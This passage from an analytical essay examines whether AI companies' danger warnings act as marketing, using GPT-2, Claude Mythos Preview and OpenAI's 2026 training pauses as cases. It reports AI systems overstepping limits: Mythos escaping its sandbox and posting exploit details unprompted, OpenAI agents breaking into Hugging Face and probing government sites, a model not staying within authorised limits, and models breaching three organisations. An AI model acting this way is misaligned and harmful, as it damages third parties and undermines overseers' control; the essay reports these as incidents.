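| Effect: warnings promote AI | Experiments on readers, or a comparison of sales with and without a warning |
| Motive: companies warn in order to promote AI | Internal messages, or a habit of warning only when it pays |
| Falsity: the capabilities don't exist | Independent tests of the systems |

A warning can promote AI even if it is true and nobody meant it as promotion. Suppose a government laboratory that sells nothing tests a model and accurately reports that the model can break into computer networks. A bank reads the report and buys the model to look for holes in its own network. The writers' strike also promoted AI without meaning to, if Doctorow is right about it, since the writers were trying to protect their pay. A false warning meant as promotion can also fail, since a company could exaggerate a danger to impress investors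 and frighten them away instead.

Critics also disagree about whether a claim must be false to count as hype. Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, or that it will soon do something it won't. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, includes any claim about capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. If someone announced in 2019, without evidence, that AI would be writing most of the code at AI companies by 2026, that claim was hype by Thais's definition but not by Blix's. It is therefore easier to show that a warning goes beyond the evidence than to show that it is false.

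The motive is plausible because technology companies have exaggerated for money before. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition test and used the result in its marketing. But a motive doesn't show whether a claim is true. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), a reply to Doctorow's latest book, likewise argues that financial misconduct by AI companies wouldn't make catastrophic risk a marketing ploy.

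A company's motive for issuing a warning affects how strong the warning is as evidence. Suppose you think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If a candid company would warn about 90% of its dangerous models and 10% of its harmless ones, its warning should raise your estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A company that uses warnings as advertisements might issue one for 90% of its models whether they were dangerous or not, in which case its warning should leave your estimate at 20%. The model is no less likely to be dangerous because the warning was an advertisement, and you would need an independent test to learn more.

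### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it might be too good at producing disinformation. It released the full model that November. Critics of later warnings often bring up this episode. RubicOnline (2026) cites a Guardian headline about bracing for "the Robot Apocalypse", and Low (2026) cites one in Slate describing the model as too dangerous to release.

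The headlines are evidence that withholding a model attracts attention, but not that it attracted customers. OpenAI had no commercial product to sell in 2019, though it could still have gained investors and recruits. The sequence of events is also weak evidence of motive, because the nine-month delay would have ended with the model's release whether it was a publicity campaign or honest caution.

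The charge of falsity mostly fails here if it concerns what GPT-2 could do, because the model did write passable paragraphs. OpenAI's fear of what would happen if people got hold of the model looks excessive in hindsight, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the feared event never happens. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI was poor at judging danger than that it lied about capability, though it still gives people a reason to discount similar warnings.

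### Claude Mythos Preview

That warning came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. According to Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, the company restricted access because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The access programme was called Project Glasswing, and its partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. RubicOnline adds that the model escaped from its sandbox and emailed a researcher when testers asked it to, then posted details of the exploit on public websites unprompted.

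Accusations of marketing followed. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes the journalist Brian Phillips, who wrote that the AI industry had made "wildly overwrought claims" from the beginning and had previously used the tactic of calling a product too dangerous to release. Low thought Anthropic was marketing cleverly by telling people they couldn't have something because it was too strong. But he didn't accuse the company of lying, and he also called Claude "the real deal" and said that businesses couldn't get enough of its coding abilities.

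Some readers did take the restriction as proof of power. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, a lawyer's column in the New York Law Journal, declared that the existence of a model too powerful for the public was reason enough to stop calling AI hype. According to Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Thomas Friedman put aside a New York Times column about the war with Iran to write about Mythos. A few columns illustrate the effect but can't show how often it happens or whether it sells anything.

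The evidence that warnings bring in money is weaker. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. But the company was already selling a popular product, and investors may have been paying for its revenue or the model's abilities, regardless of the warning. Anthropic was privately held, so it had no daily share price that could show a sudden reaction. It would be useful to compare corporate orders after a restricted release with orders after an ordinary release of a similarly capable model.

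The capability claim is easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network that took 32 steps to attack. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a simulation can't show how it would perform against a company whose staff were fighting back. But the result rules out the possibility that Anthropic made up the model's hacking ability. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the capabilities mattered, although not all accepted the most alarming claims.

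Marcus replied that Mythos was not far off the existing trend. That is a fair objection to anyone who called it a sudden leap, but a model can be on trend and still be dangerous, because steady progress can eventually produce dangerous capabilities.

Two months after the announcement, Marcus mocked Anthropic for adding some guardrails and selling the model to anyone who could pay, just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. The timing is consistent with both a commercial motive and Anthropic's stated reason, because a model with working safeguards is a different product from the one it withheld, and the delay could have given software makers time to repair flaws. Project Glasswing's partners are also consistent with both explanations, since they maintain software that needs securing and are customers any AI company would want.

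None of this is very relevant to the risk of extinction. The institute tested whether a model could attack a network, so someone could accept its result and still agree with Bender and Hanna that p(doom) is a fantasy.

### Warnings that are hard to explain as marketing

The critics' best evidence of motive is how the companies behave. Naureckas asks why people who say AI might destroy humanity keep building it. In a passage quoted in the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna say people worried about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions. Instead, they say, there is "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy.

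A company head can answer that rivals would build the technology anyway and that it is better for a careful company to be in front. This answer is convenient but coherent. Someone who believes it could put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still keep building the technology. Doing so therefore casts doubt on his sincerity but doesn't show that he is lying. Even some writers who dislike both doomers and accelerationists allow that the belief may be sincere. Prospect described both camps as sincere, and New Lines' *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* concedes that the people issuing warnings "might actually believe it".

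If warnings were simply a good way to sell AI, you would expect most people who sell it to issue them. But Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, insists the danger is imaginary, and Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement. A critic can reply that different companies choose different advertising strategies. If so, you can't predict from someone's financial interest in AI whether they will warn people about it or reassure them.

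Many people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. New Lines traces the ideas to LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, long before there was a chatbot industry to promote. Hinton had left Google by the time he became well known for his warnings. Bengio runs LawZero, which aims to make safe AI a public good, so alarm might help him raise money but not sell subscriptions. Doctorow, who debated Bengio in Montreal in April 2026, described him as "very smart" and "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman.

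Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) discusses another such person, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. They describe his "descent into doomerism", which suggests that they think he has been misled rather than bought. This is Vinsel's original idea, in which the critic is the seller's dupe. It keeps the charges that warnings promote AI and that their claims are false, but drops the charge about motive for everyone it covers. It also fits Sanders better than Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and can judge them without relying on companies' publicity.

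### The pauses of 2026

Actions that go against a company's commercial interests should be better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. OpenAI took several such actions in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models again after disclosing that agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

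This last reason makes a poor advertisement. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too good at a difficult job, which might attract a buyer. OpenAI's problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra might act without its owner's permission, which gives a bank or hospital good reason to avoid it.

The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to explain as a publicity stunt. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI didn't choose when the public heard about it. Later that month Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Although both incidents made the agents look skilled, they also made the companies look careless.

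Critics can answer that costly caution may still be advertising. Companies often buy expensive advertising, and an investor might conclude that a company wouldn't stop its most valuable work unless it had built something astonishing. A company with no real safety problem would pause only if it expected the publicity to be worth more than the delay cost. A pause is therefore evidence of a real problem if the delay cost more than the publicity was worth. Outsiders know neither figure, though a two-week pause costs less than abandoning a release.

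Even a pause that clearly lost money wouldn't prove that OpenAI's leaders feared extinction, because they might have feared lawsuits, new laws or another humiliating break-in instead. The pauses are evidence against the idea that the companies' warnings are nothing but marketing, but they don't show how much of the motive is marketing. They also don't answer the charge that warnings have the effect of advertising, since a sincere pause could impress investors as much as a cynical one.

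### What a warner can do

Someone who wants to warn people without promoting AI could argue only about conditional risk, which left Clara's estimate of AI's power unchanged. But a listener who thinks powerful AI is a fantasy would then have no reason to treat the problem as urgent, and a speaker who privately expects powerful AI by 2030 would be leaving out a large part of what she believes.

Warnings about documented failures are less likely to act as advertising. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that Vinsel has urged researchers to take a similar approach, complaining that they prefer the latest hyped technologies to ones that already cause harm. Bender and Hanna give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition system had matched his driving licence to a video of somebody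 else. That story doesn't make the system attractive to buyers, but it can't support a warning about AI takeover either, because it shows a system failing at its task. The Hugging Face break-in can support such a warning, but it also advertises the agents' skill.

She could also describe capabilities more exactly. Thais recommends saying, for instance, that a model scored highly on a particular test, not that it understands language. By the same standard, "finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts" is better than "superhuman hacker", because the listener learns that the model failed more often than it succeeded. But exact descriptions attract less attention, and they won't stop people from being impressed by capabilities that are impressive.

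Doctorow's reply to Bengio suggests campaigning for measures that are worth taking even if the forecast is wrong. Doctorow doesn't believe in superhuman AI, but he and Bengio both want open digital public goods that outsiders can inspect. Doctorow wants them as protection from powerful corporations, and he offers to help Bengio fight the "evil god" afterwards if it still threatens to appear. Someone who warns of catastrophe and accepts that offer needn't convince anyone that AI is powerful. But they may have to leave out the measures they consider most important, such as a halt to training the largest models, which people who doubt AI's power are unlikely to support.
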